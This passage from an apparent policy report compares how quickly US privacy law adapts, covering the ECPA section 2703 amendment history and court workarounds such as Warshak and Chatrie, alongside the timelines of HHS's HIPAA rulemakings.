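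There is some evidence on the significant rules, however, and it does not support him. In their earlier study of all agencies, Yackee and Yackee found no statistically significant difference in delay between rules that agencies had labeled economically significant and other rules. Johnson's EPA results are similar. Pierce writes that every study of such rules has found strong evidence of ossification, but also that most of those studies covered one rule or a few, and that nobody had measured a large sample from start to finish.

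Pierce's second complaint is that the time was counted from too late a point. Courts strike down a final rule that strays too far from its proposal, so agencies do most of the work before they publish anything. Pierce cites Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, who traced 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found an average of four years of work before the proposal and one and a half after it. He applies that ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that its two-year rules took six to eight years from start to finish.

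The ratio can't support that strong a conclusion, because emission standards for toxic pollutants are among the most technical rules the government writes, while Interior's sample includes rules on vocational training for Native Americans and permits to use federal land. But it does show that the work before a proposal is published can take longer than the public process that follows. Yackee and Yackee concede this, and add that if agencies now spend more time preparing proposals than they did in the 1950s, their comparison understates the slowdown. They suggest that future researchers study rules that Congress ordered an agency to write, and measure the time from the date of the statute.

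Pierce also rejects 1975 as a dividing line. Lower courts had already burdened rulemaking in the 1960s and early 1970s, and the Supreme Court removed some of the burden in decisions of 1973 and 1978, so neither period cleanly shows rulemaking with or without ossification. He would rather compare rules from before and after 1906, when Congress first combined mandatory procedures with court review of an agency's decisions. His earlier example is a steamboat safety board, created in 1852, which had to give reasons for its actions but was not subject to court review. Within five years it had cut boiler explosions by 80%. By contrast, the modern highway safety agency took almost twenty years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard.

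These two cases were chosen because they are striking, so the Yackees' point about anecdotes applies to them. The best evidence for Pierce's side is that the share of Interior's rules finished within 200 days fell by half, yet he describes the change in speed as relatively small.

He proposes using the deadlines Congress sets to judge whether a rule takes "too long". EPA met only 17% of the 328 rulemaking deadlines in the Clean Air Act, according to a 1985 report. The agency may have been unable to move faster, or Congress may have set dates that no agency could meet. Incentives also matter. A Fish and Wildlife Service employee told the Yackees that the service gives absolute priority to deadlines set by courts and has some latitude with deadlines set by Congress.

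Long delays can come from within an agency, not only from procedure imposed on it. The Food and Drug Administration began a proceeding in 1959 to decide what share of peanut butter must be peanuts, and the case ended in 1970. It used a formal, trial-like process, which is slow, but a scholar who studied the case attributed much of the delay to officials who thought the question unimportant. At the Department of the Interior, some rule writers described the department's lawyers as a "black hole" where drafts vanished for months or years.

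The dispute remains open. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2024), a later paper by the same two researchers, says that scholars routinely assert ossification but rarely test it.

### How often agencies revise old rules

Even a perfect measure of how long rules take would not also show whether agencies revisit rules they have already issued. O'Connell's database doesn't distinguish rules that amend older rules from those that start something new.

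In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West, McGarity and colleagues (2017) studied revision directly. They traced every later change they could find to 183 rules issued since the mid-1970s, covering four complete programs at three agencies. McGarity is the scholar most identified with the ossification thesis.

Agencies had revised 73% of the 183 original rules at least once, and usually more than once, for a total of 462 revisions. EPA had revised 88 of its 102 rules on toxic air pollution and chemical testing, the workplace safety agency 22 of its 40 rules, and the FCC 23 of its 41 broadcasting rules. The FCC figure is the closest any of these studies comes to a count for technology law.

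That last figure probably understates how often the FCC changed its rules, because 42% of the 23 were revisions of something older. The case studies also suggest that the changes were substantial. In one, an appeals court threw out the FCC's 1991 limits on television networks' financial stake in the programs they aired, and the FCC rewrote them. In another, Congress stepped in partway through on the side of full-power stations, and the FCC had to revise its low-power FM radio rules to match. Much of the pressure for these changes came from courts and rival broadcasters rather than from new devices.

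Agencies manage this much revision partly by avoiding notice and comment, the procedure that is supposed to deter revision. Only about a third of the revisions went through it. For many of the others, agencies relied on the exception for changes too minor to need public comment. At the FCC, 38% of revisions had full notice and comment, and about another quarter had other input from interested groups, mostly petitions.

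Formal review programs prompted fewer than 1% of the revisions, even though presidents since Jimmy Carter have told agencies to re-examine their old rules and a 1980 statute requires some re-examination. Agencies usually gave their own reasons for acting, and pressure from interest groups was the next most common reason. Agencies fix what someone complains about, so an outdated rule that suits every organized group may go unnoticed for years.

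### When a revision is an update

The 73% figure includes revisions of every size, such as one in 1989 when the workplace safety agency changed "of" to "or" in a table heading in its formaldehyde rule.

The invented agency now has ten rules, and technology has overtaken five of them. Over a decade the agency revises eight of the ten. Six of those revisions only correct an address or a cross-reference, and the other two replace an outdated requirement. The 80% revision rate makes the rulebook look well maintained, but the agency has fixed only two of the five outdated rules, or 40%. The rules it left alone don't need revision if they still work.

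Sorting revisions by length would not solve this, because a tiny edit can matter a great deal. In its rules on concrete construction, the workplace safety agency replaced "should" with "shall" and called the change a correction of a technical error, but the edit turned a recommendation into a legal duty. The agencies' own labels do not help much either. EPA described an exemption from a federal permit program for a group of small solvent-cleaning machines as noncontroversial and issued it without notice and comment. It also revised one chemical-testing rule five times in six years, and *Dynamic Rulemaking* concludes that the small changes together were significant. To tell whether a revision was an update, a reader has to compare the old and new text and know what the rule is for.

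Some changes have more to do with elections than with the subject of the rule. O'Connell studied Unified Agenda reports from 1983 to 2003. With other political factors held constant, ten major agencies completed about 42% more rules between November 1 and Inauguration Day in a president's last year than in the same period of other years. Presidents generally started fewer rules in the first year of a term than in later years. After George H. W. Bush lost the 1992 election, the Interior Department issued 62 proposals before he left office, compared with 17 or 18 in each of the four other transitions she examined. Agencies also withdrew unfinished proposals when control of Congress or the White House changed.

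Her data cover only a few transitions and rely on what agencies chose to report, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But a burst of rulemaking in December of an election year is weak evidence that an agency was keeping up with technology.

### What the averages say about the four regimes

These studies don't apply to ECPA because they all count regulations, and ECPA's access rules are in the statute. The time a typical federal rule takes doesn't indicate how soon Congress will revisit a provision on stored email.

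The HIPAA rules do go through notice and comment, so as a first estimate from the averages, a final rule should follow within about two years of the department's published proposal. This estimate fits routine revisions better than the original privacy rule, which launched a new regulatory program and is closer to the high-stakes rules Pierce had in mind. Because HIPAA called for rules, the time they took can be measured from the statute's date, as the Yackees suggest.

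The FCC revised 23 of 41 rules, so it does amend its regulations. But those rules cover broadcasting, and most of the dispute over the 1996 Act has been about telephone networks and broadband. A revision rate also doesn't measure whether changes last. If the FCC changes a classification and then changes it back, the rate counts two revisions even though the classification is the same as before.

The timing studies don't cover export controls, because when an agency issues a rule without first proposing it, there is no interval between proposal and final rule to measure. Revision counts are available, but they are likely to be high however well the rules are maintained, because each amendment takes the agency so little effort.

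## Amendment history: the Electronic Communications Privacy Act

The Wiretap Act of 1968 regulated only the interception of sounds, so digital messages fell largely outside it. Congress passed ECPA 18 years later to update the law for newer technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* recounts that Senator Patrick Leahy called the existing law "hopelessly out of date" when he introduced the bill. Brookings reports that Congress expected ECPA to last a decade, perhaps two, before it needed updating; the statute turned 40 in October 2026.

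### What the statute covers

ECPA has three titles. Title I extended the Wiretap Act to electronic messages, so police need a judge's approval to intercept emails in transit, as they do for phone calls. Title III regulates pen registers, devices that record the numbers a person dials or the addresses on their emails. Title II, usually called the Stored Communications Act, covers what a provider already holds. It bars providers from voluntarily giving customers' messages to the government, with exceptions such as emergencies, and sets out how the government can compel disclosure. Investigators now rely more on stored messages than on live interception, so nearly all the debate over reform concerns Title II.

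Section 2703 of title 18 of the US Code specifies whether the government needs a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to compel disclosure. Many agencies can issue a subpoena without asking a judge, and the subpoena need only seek material relevant to an investigation. For a court order, the government must give a judge "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to think the material is relevant to a criminal case. A warrant requires probable cause, the same standard as for searching a house.

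Under the 180-day rule, police need a warrant only for newer messages. If they use a subpoena or court order to get an older one, they must notify the customer, but they can delay the notice.

Suppose an email arrives on January 1 and the recipient never opens it. In March the police need a warrant to get it from the provider, but from July a subpoena is enough. If the recipient opened the email on January 2, the requirement depends on the court. Some federal courts have held that an opened email is no longer in "electronic storage" under the statute, which would let the police use a subpoena on January 3. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that a copy left on the server after the user downloads it can still count as a backup and so keep its protection.

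Courts also have to fit each new service into one of two categories that Congress defined in 1986, services for sending messages and services for storing or processing data. Only the sending services carry the 180 days of warrant protection. The Ninth Circuit treated a text-messaging company as a sending service, while another federal court treated YouTube, as a host of private videos, as a storage service. Under these rulings, a private video had less protection than a text message from the day its owner uploaded it. Kerr (2013) lists this division among the parts of ECPA that changing technology has made obsolete.

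The 180-day limit was reasonable in 1986. Calabrese (2015) told a House committee that disk space was extremely expensive at the time and that nobody contemplated long-term storage. The Senate Judiciary Committee (1986) noted that providers often kept copies of messages for about three months to protect their systems against failure. In 2013, the committee wrote that Congress had thought six months was the longest a provider might store an email.

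Cheap storage reversed the effect of the 180-day threshold. If a person has received mail at a steady rate for ten years and kept all of it, about 95% of it is more than 180 days old and so gets less protection under the statute.

### Fourteen amendments to one section

Georgetown Law's *Installing Updates to ECPA* (2026), an invitation to an anniversary conference, describes ECPA as a statute that "looks much the same today as it did four decades ago". The source credit for section 2703 in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lists 14 laws that amended the section after 1986, and the notes below it give the words each law changed. The table sorts these laws by whether they made government access easier, made it harder, added a new subject or only tidied the text.

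| Date | Public law | Change to section 2703 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 1988 | 100-690 | Added trial subpoenas to the permitted kinds; named the courts that can issue orders | Widens access |
| Sept. 1994 | 103-322 | Corrected a cross-reference | Clerical |
| Oct. 1994 | 103-414 | Raised the standard for court orders; ended subpoena access to most account records | Tightens access |
| Apr. 1996 | 104-132 | Required providers to preserve evidence for 90 days on request | New subject |
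| Oct. 1996 | 104-293 | Added "local and long distance" to the phone records available by subpoena | Widens access |
| Oct. 1996 | 104-294 | Corrected a cross-reference | Clerical |
| June 1998 | 105-184 | Let investigators of telemarketing fraud get a telemarketer's name and address by written request | Widens access |
| Oct. 2001 | 107-56 | Brought in voicemail; added network addresses, session times and payment details to the subpoena list; let courts issue warrants beyond their districts | Widens access |
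| Nov. 2002 | 107-273 | Let officers stay away while a provider carries out a warrant; realigned a margin | Widens access |
| Nov. 2002 | 107-296 | Broadened providers' protection from lawsuits over disclosure | Widens access |
| Jan. 2006 | 109-162 | Deleted a stray "or" | Clerical |
| Oct. 2009 | 111-79 | Loosened the description of the courts that can issue warrants | Widens access |
| Dec. 2016 | 114-328 | Added warrants issued in courts-martial | Widens access |
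| Mar. 2018 | 115-141 | Let providers contest demands that conflict with foreign law | New subject |

The credit also lists a November 2018 law, which renumbered part of the Homeland Security Act but did not change section 2703. The credit lists no later law in a June 2026 copy of the U.S. Code, current through Public Law 119-99.

Eight of the 14 laws widened access, three were clerical, two added a subject and one tightened access. Some of these labels are debatable. The 2009 change could be counted as clerical, and the duty to preserve evidence helps investigators even though it does not itself widen their access. The tally also gives the 2001 rewrite the same weight as a four-word change about phone records. But under any plausible classification, at most one amendment mainly tightened access.

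That amendment, from October 1994, was substantial. Before it, the government could get a court order by showing "reason to believe" that records were relevant to "a legitimate law enforcement inquiry". Congress replaced this with the present requirement of specific facts. It also stopped investigators from using a subpoena for account records beyond a short list of basics, such as a customer's name, address and phone bills. Congress made these changes in the same law that required telephone carriers to keep their networks open to wiretaps, which law enforcement wanted.

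Congress updated the short list of subscriber records in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The 1994 version covered roughly what appears on a phone bill. The new one added session times, temporarily assigned network addresses and credit card numbers, which investigators need to trace someone online. Congress thus repaired an outdated provision after seven years. It put an expiry date on some of the 2001 surveillance changes but not on this one.

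The 2001 law also inserted the words "wire or" into the sentences that contain the 180-day limit, which brought voicemail under the section. This was worse than leaving the limit alone, because it extended the limit to another kind of message fifteen years after Congress set it. Congress edited the same subsection again in 2009 and 2016 and kept the limit at 180 days both times.

Congress gives some amendments little attention. In September 1994 it corrected a cross-reference that pointed to the wrong section. Six weeks later it rewrote the sentence and put the wrong number back. It corrected the number again in 1996, and the sequence counts as two updates in a tally of amendments.

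Congress has repeatedly revisited another part of the Stored Communications Act, an exception in the neighboring section on voluntary disclosure that lets a provider give the government messages in an emergency. Congress created the exception in 2001 and rewrote it in 2002 so that a provider needed only a good-faith belief in the danger. In 2006 it required the Justice Department to report how often it received such disclosures, and in 2015 it extended the reporting requirement to emergency disclosures of account records.

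No agency could have done this work, because the only power to make regulations in section 2703 belongs to the president and concerns warrants in courts-martial. If the 180-day limit had been in a regulation, an agency could have changed or removed it.

### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act, which amended the statute in 2018, settled a dispute over email stored abroad. A federal magistrate judge had issued Microsoft a warrant for the contents of a customer's account. Microsoft refused to produce the messages, which were on a server in Dublin, arguing that American judges cannot authorize searches in other countries. The magistrate and a district judge ruled against the company, reasoning that a warrant under section 2703 works partly like a subpoena, which reaches whatever its recipient controls, wherever it is. In July 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled for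 Microsoft.

Congress responded in 20 months. It found that the inability to obtain data stored abroad was impeding investigations, and that providers could face an American order to disclose data that foreign law required them to keep private. The act requires providers to produce data wherever they store it, but a provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States. The judge weighs factors such as the importance of the evidence and the penalties the provider might face.

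These agreements also let the partner government send its own orders directly to American providers. The act lets the attorney general approve them with the agreement of the secretary of state. The attorney general has to review each approval every five years, and it ends if not renewed. This is the most adaptable mechanism in the area, but Brookings reports only two agreements so far, so a provider's right to object covers very few countries.

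The CLOUD Act shows that Congress can amend ECPA. The LEADS Act, a bill pending in 2015, would have both addressed data stored overseas and repealed the 180-day rule. In the CLOUD Act, Congress addressed overseas data differently and left the 180-day rule in place. One difference is that both investigators and technology companies had something to gain from the CLOUD Act, while repealing the rule would give investigators nothing.

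### How courts and companies worked around the text

The 180-day rule lost most of its practical force through the fraud case against Steven Warshak, whose company, Berkeley Premium Nutraceuticals, sold the herbal supplement Enzyte. In 2005 investigators used a subpoena and a court order to obtain 27,000 of his emails from NuVox, his internet provider. Under section 2703 the government can do without a warrant only if it notifies the customer. But a magistrate allowed it to delay the notice, and it did not notify Warshak until May 31, 2006, more than a year after the order, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Steven Warshak, Plaintiff-appellee, v. United States of America, Defendant-appellant* (2007).

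In December 2010, the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* that Warshak had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the emails NuVox stored (Boggs, 2010). The government therefore needed a warrant to obtain them, and the statute was unconstitutional to the extent that it permitted otherwise. The court still allowed prosecutors to use the emails because the agents had relied on the outdated statute in good faith.

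The ruling binds only federal courts in four states, but practice changed nationally. According to the ACLU, FBI director James Comey said in 2014 that the bureau always obtained a warrant for the contents of communications, and that reform "won't have any effect on our practice". By then the statute's text on old email had no practical effect at the government's largest investigative agency. For messages more than 180 days old, the warrant requirement comes from *Warshak* and the practice that followed it rather than the statute, although *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, states that stored content "already carries its own statutory warrant requirement".

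*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned a different part of section 2703. Investigators had used the court order that Congress strengthened in 1994 to obtain wireless carriers' records of which towers a customer's phone connected to. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of these records is a search, which generally requires a warrant. The 1994 amendment, the only one that tightened access, therefore fell short of this requirement. The text still appears to allow the government to use such an order for location records.

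*Chatrie v. United States* began with the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Witnesses and surveillance footage showed the robber apparently talking on a cell phone. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google had this data because its Location History feature recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 meters.

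Section 2703 contains no procedure for geofence warrants, which seek to identify people from the phones that were near a place. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and it worked out a procedure with law enforcement officials. Google first gave police anonymous data on every phone in the area, then more data on a shorter list, and finally names. In *Chatrie*, the police asked for more data on all 19 phones in the first batch but settled for nine after Google insisted on a shorter list. Google eventually named three people, including Okello Chatrie. An agency with rulemaking power might have put the procedure out for public comment.

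On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining the location data was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result on other grounds. The government had argued that people give up their privacy in information they hand to a company, as the Court held in the 1970s for bank records and dialed phone numbers. Kagan replied that people do not share their location in any ordinary sense just by using their phones.

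The ruling came too late to affect Google's Location History, the service at issue. In July 2025 Google began storing that data on users' own devices, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for it. Justice Alito, dissenting, cited this as a reason the Court should not have taken the case. The decision may not help Chatrie either, since NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that courts will find the police relied on their warrant in good faith. The ruling matters more for other companies, and the same analysis gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects customers' precise locations.

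| Case | What investigators obtained | Time from search to ruling | What the ruling left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warshak*, Sixth Circuit, 2010 | Emails, with a subpoena and a court order | More than 5½ years | The law outside four states |
| *Carpenter*, Supreme Court, 2018 | Cell-tower records, with court orders | More than 7 years | Periods under seven days; live tracking; data on every phone that used a tower |
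| *Chatrie*, Supreme Court, 2026 | Google location data, with a geofence warrant | 7 years and 2 weeks | Whether the warrant was valid; searches of other company databases |

*Chatrie* also strengthened *Warshak* without ruling on email. Kagan listed emails among the things a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. That passage was an illustration and does not bind lower courts, but it makes it harder to imagine the Supreme Court approving warrantless access to old email. Senator Wyden had complained four weeks earlier, in early June, that only one appeals court decision protected old messages.

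The two Supreme Court cases took longer than *Warshak*, and Congress passed the CLOUD Act in less than a third of the time either Supreme Court case took. Courts were faster on old email only because Congress did not act.

### Why the Email Privacy Act has not passed

Efforts to amend ECPA's protections predate *Warshak*. In October 2000, the House Judiciary Committee sent a bill to the full House (*Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2000*, 2000), but it did not become law. The current campaign began in March 2010, when a coalition of technology companies, privacy groups and academics asked Leahy to update the statute. In 2011, he introduced a bill to require a warrant for the contents of any message, whatever its age.

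The next year Leahy tried to attach the warrant rule to a video privacy bill, but the final bill left it out. In 2013 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a new version, but the full Senate never took it up. In the House, 272 members, well over half, sponsored the similar Email Privacy Act, but it got no floor vote either.

Civil regulators, led by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), raised the most specific objection. Only criminal investigators can get a warrant, and the SEC investigates securities fraud as a civil matter, so a warrant requirement would stop it from getting emails from providers. It could still demand them from the person under investigation, but it told the Senate committee that targets delete messages or refuse to hand them over, and that they would be less forthcoming if they knew the agency could not check with the provider. The SEC asked for a new court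 order for civil agencies, with a standard close to the one for a criminal warrant, rather than asking to keep its subpoenas.

The SEC's request was reasonable and addressed a real gap in the bill. Privacy groups answered that the SEC had not sought email from providers since *Warshak*, had seldom done so before, and could ask a court to enforce a subpoena against the target. They also feared that the SEC would pass emails to prosecutors who would otherwise have needed a warrant, and that providers would hand over messages between a target and a lawyer without anyone filtering them. As a compromise, the sponsors added a clause confirming that agencies could still subpoena the sender, the recipient, or a company that runs its own email system, but this did not help the SEC when an individual had deleted the messages.

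Police were also concerned that the existing emergency exception allows a provider to disclose messages but does not require it to. Investigators looking for a kidnapped child therefore depend on a company's staff to decide whether the threat is serious enough. The 2015 versions of the bill also went well beyond the 180-day rule. They required police to notify the customer within ten days of getting the messages, unless a court allowed a delay. Under existing law, a warrant served on an email provider required no notice to the customer. Each addition strengthened privacy protection and gave law enforcement another reason to oppose the bill.

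The House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016) is dated April 26, 2016, and the House passed the bill unanimously that week. The Senate Judiciary Committee then put the bill on its agenda, and a dispute began over whether to strengthen the emergency exception, which Just Security's *ECPA Reform* called a loophole. Senator John Cornyn also proposed an amendment to let the FBI obtain records of people's email and internet use without a judge's approval. The sponsors withdrew the bill from the committee's agenda.

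The gridlock model does not explain this failure, because nobody in the House voted to keep the old rule. The bill failed because its popularity made it a good vehicle for other changes to surveillance law, on which senators disagreed. Opponents could block it without defending the old rule, by making repeal depend on something more controversial.

The source credit suggests a related reason. Most of the 14 amendments were small parts of larger laws, so they did not need floor time of their own. The court-martial clause was in title 57 of one division of a defense act, and the CLOUD Act was a division of a spending act. The Email Privacy Act has usually been a separate bill that needs its own floor time.

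The workaround might also have reduced the pressure for repeal, since few people now lose their privacy to the 180-day rule. The evidence is mixed. ZwillGen writes that interest in reform grew after *Warshak*, and Brookings counts bills to update ECPA in every Congress for the past 15 years. But senators can more easily postpone repealing a rule that the FBI has stopped using.

### The proposals of 2026

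On June 2, 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in each chamber reintroduced the Email Privacy Act. Rep. Warren Davidson's office lists supporters from across the political spectrum, including Americans for Prosperity, the US Chamber of Commerce, Demand Progress and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The bill would require a warrant for messages of any age and let providers tell customers about government demands unless a court forbids it. Law360's *House Passes Bill To Curb Secret Prosecutor Orders* reports that the House has also passed, by voice vote, a separate bill on the secrecy orders that keep providers silent. Neither bill has become law.

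Lawfare's *Installing Updates to ECPA*, a set of papers published in March, contains draft statutory language for six further repairs. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) would replace the exceptions with one warrant rule for all content. They would also redefine "processing services", a term from the era of rented mainframe time, to suit current computing, including AI. Their draft would let courts exclude stored messages that the government obtained in breach of the statute, a remedy ECPA lacks. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, proposes the same remedy and would raise the standard for pen registers to match the one for comparable stored records, so that the rules no longer depend on whether police collect the data live or afterward.

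David Kris proposes letting customers name a trusted third party in advance. When a secrecy order bars a provider from telling a customer, the provider could alert that third party with a court's approval. Jennifer Daskal would make CLOUD Act agreements easier to reach, including with the European Union, and would bar their use to support foreign demands that companies break their own encryption.

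The two papers on location data take different approaches to the risk of writing another dated rule. Jim Dempsey would require a warrant whenever the government acquires a phone's location, whether from a carrier, an app, its own equipment or a data broker. Covering brokers matters because the Fourth Amendment may not apply when the government buys the records. Paul Ohm would ban searches that look for unknown people in a company's database, with a narrow exception for geofence warrants. The exception would write a tighter version of Google's three-step procedure into the statute, with a judge supervising. Google designed those steps for a database that it no longer keeps on its servers. The rule would still apply to other companies that do keep such data, but part of its text would be out of date when Congress passed it, because it would describe an arrangement from 2019.

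## Rulemaking records: HIPAA

Unlike ECPA, HIPAA lets the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrite most of the law's privacy and security requirements without Congress. Since 1998 HHS has published eight major proposed rules and finalized seven, which took from five months to almost six years each.

### A deadline with a default

HIPAA became law on August 21, 1996. Its main purpose was to help people keep health insurance when they changed jobs, but one subtitle ordered HHS to standardize electronic transactions between doctors and insurers. This would increase the amount of medical information passing between computers, and the subtitle also dealt with the security and privacy of that information.

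Congress postponed the decision on privacy standards when it passed HIPAA. The act, which HHS's planning office, ASPE, publishes as *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996* (1996), gave the health secretary 12 months to recommend standards and Congress until the act's third anniversary to pass a privacy law. If Congress failed to do so, HHS had to issue final regulations within 42 months of enactment, as the trade newsletter Pink Sheet explained when the bill passed in *Medical information privacy legislation given three-year deadline in insurance reform law*.

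The State of Tennessee's *History of HIPAA* records that the HHS secretary's recommendations arrived in September 1997, three weeks late, and that Congress missed its August 21, 1999 deadline to pass a privacy law. HHS published its own proposal that November and the final Privacy Rule on December 28, 2000.

Under HIPAA's default, disagreement in Congress led to a federal privacy regulation, so opponents could not prevent one by blocking every bill. ECPA has no such clause.

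HHS still missed its own deadline. The 42 months ended on February 21, 2000, but HHS had extended the comment period to February 17, which left four days to read the comments and write a final rule. It published the rule ten months late. Congress also received its copy late, and a major rule can take effect only 60 days after Congress receives it. HHS therefore moved the effective date to April 14, 2001, in a correction issued without public comment (Federal Register, 2001). Most organizations had two years from then to comply, so patients waited until April 2003 for the protections.

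Section 1174 of the Social Security Act, where Congress put HIPAA's rulemaking clauses, requires HHS to review its standards and modify them as it thinks appropriate, "but not more frequently than once every 12 months" (Social Security Administration, *Timetables for Adoption of Standards*). HHS may not change a standard during the standard's first year unless organizations could not otherwise comply. Each change must minimize disruption and cost, and a neighboring section gives organizations at least 180 days to adapt.

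The 12-month limit, which Congress evidently set because it worried that HHS would revise its rules too often, has hardly mattered. Major revisions of the Privacy Rule came 20 months after the original, then more than ten years later, then more than eleven years, then two and a half years. HHS made some narrower amendments in between, but it could have revised the rule far more often than it did.

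### Seven finished rules and one unfinished

The table gives the months from publication of the proposed rule to publication of the final rule. Most of the recent dates come from *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026), a history by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The dates for the newest rule come from *Department of Health and Human Services* (December 3, 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress on every major rule.

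| Rule | Proposed | Final | Months | What prompted it | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Rule | Aug. 1998 | Feb. 2003 | 54 | Order in the 1996 act | Required safeguards for electronic health information |
| Privacy Rule | Nov. 1999 | Dec. 2000 | 14 | The 1996 act's default | Limited disclosure; gave patients a right to their records |
| First Privacy Rule revision | Mar. 2002 | Aug. 2002 | 5 | New president; complaints from providers | Dropped required consent for treatment and payment |
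| Omnibus Rule | July 2010 | Jan. 2013 | 30 | Order in the 2009 HITECH Act | Applied the rules directly to contractors |
| Substance-use records | Dec. 2022 | Feb. 2024 | 14 | Order in the 2020 CARES Act | Brought rules on addiction-treatment records closer to HIPAA |
| Reproductive health | Apr. 2023 | Apr. 2024 | 12 | A 2022 Supreme Court ruling | Barred disclosures used to investigate lawful care |
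| Coordinated-care revision of the Privacy Rule | Jan. 2021 | Nov. 2026 | 70 | Deregulation program; a court ruling | Halved the time for giving patients their records |
| Security Rule overhaul | Jan. 2025 | Projected July 2027 | 30 if on time | Rise in large data breaches | Would make every listed safeguard mandatory |

HHS finished four of the seven rules within 14 months, well under the two years one would expect from the averages for all agencies. The other three took two and a half, four and a half and nearly six years.

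Congress ordered four of the eight rulemakings, and courts or elections did much to bring about three more. Only the Security Rule overhaul began mainly as a response to technology and attacks on it, although Congress wrote HITECH partly because health records were moving onto computers. HHS does revise its rules, but seldom because its own staff noticed that new technology had made one obsolete.

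### Elections and courts

Each of HHS's five quickest rules was proposed and finished under one president, while the two slowest were each still pending when at least one president left office. This is limited evidence that a change of president delays rules, because any rule that takes five years will span an inauguration. The first Security Rule had already been pending for 29 months when Bill Clinton left office. An election clearly explains the delay only for the coordinated-care revision.

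According to HHS, that project began with a public request for information in 2018. The agency estimated that its proposals would save $3.2 billion over five years. HHS released them on December 10, 2020, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS proposes changes to HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2020). The Federal Register published them on January 21, 2021, the day after Joe Biden took office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Will the Biden Administration Complete the "Regulatory Sprint"* (2021) described the proposal as part of the previous administration's program to improve care coordination. Troutman Pepper Locke found that the proposal remained dormant throughout Biden's term.

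Donald Trump's second administration revived the proposed changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule. HHS consulted tribal governments in February 2026 (*Tribal Consultation on Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*), sent the final rule for White House review in early April, and published it on November 19. Alder's (2026) *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* counts five years, 11 months and six days for the whole process, measured between the announcements of the proposed and final rules rather than their publication dates.

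HHS does not seem to have rethought the rule's purpose during the wait. In 2020 the hospital association reported that HHS wanted to change standards that might impede "value-based care", which pays providers for results instead of the number of services. GAO gave almost the same reason in its 2026 report.

Some details did change. The original Privacy Rule gave a hospital 30 days to answer a patient's request for records, with one 30-day extension. HHS proposed cutting both to 15 days. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule sets a 15-day deadline but keeps the 30-day extension. Organizations must comply from mid-July 2027. The rule also requires them to post their fees online and to send records to a patient's chosen app for free, and it allows more sharing with social services.

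In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine still expected HHS to leave out the 15-day deadline, because the department's published agenda listed a separate proposal on it for November. HHS instead finalized the deadline that November. The agenda is therefore a poor guide to whether the Security Rule overhaul will arrive in July 2027.

The 30-day deadline made sense when a clerk had to find and photocopy a paper file. HHS took nearly eight years from its first request for information to change it, which is slow. But the deadline was set by regulation and did change, unlike the 180-day rule in ECPA, which is a statute.

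Courts ruled against HHS twice, both times because it had exceeded its statutory authority. In *Ciox Health v. Azar* (2020), a federal district court struck down part of the Omnibus Rule that let patients direct any of their records to a third party, because HITECH gave them that right only for an electronic health record. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the new Privacy Rule to repair that wording, and Pennic reports that the rule now defines "electronic health record".

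The second loss was much larger. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and the Biden administration feared that states would use medical records to prosecute patients and doctors. HHS responded with the *HIPAA Privacy Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (2024), published 12 months after the proposal and 22 months after *Dobbs*. It prohibited disclosures meant to punish people for lawful reproductive care. In June 2025, a year after the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a federal judge in Texas vacated most of the rule. According to the HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*, the judge found that HHS had exceeded its statutory authority and limited states' ability to enforce their own laws.

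HHS, by then under Trump, chose not to appeal. Repealing the rule the ordinary way would have taken a second rulemaking and probably a lawsuit, and accepting the court defeat achieved nearly the same result. The fastest major rule since 2002 was therefore also the least durable. It moved quickly because Biden cared about the subject, and it was vulnerable because his opponents cared just as much.

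In 2002 a new administration revised the rule through notice and comment in less than five months. The Clinton administration had required doctors to get a patient's consent before using records for treatment, payment or routine operations. HHS under George W. Bush replaced that requirement with a general permission, arguing that, for example, a pharmacist could not begin to fill a phoned-in prescription until a new customer had signed a form. In *The Elimination of Consent* (2010), the campaign group Patient Privacy Rights treats the change as the loss of the rule's main protection. HHS made the change eight months before the compliance date, so the consent requirement never bound anyone.

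### Whether orders from Congress speed HHS up

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH) was part of the economic stimulus law of February 2009. It paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records and directed HHS to strengthen the privacy and security rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* describes health privacy as to some extent a secondary aim of broader health care reform. ECPA's amendments were similarly passed as part of defense and spending bills.

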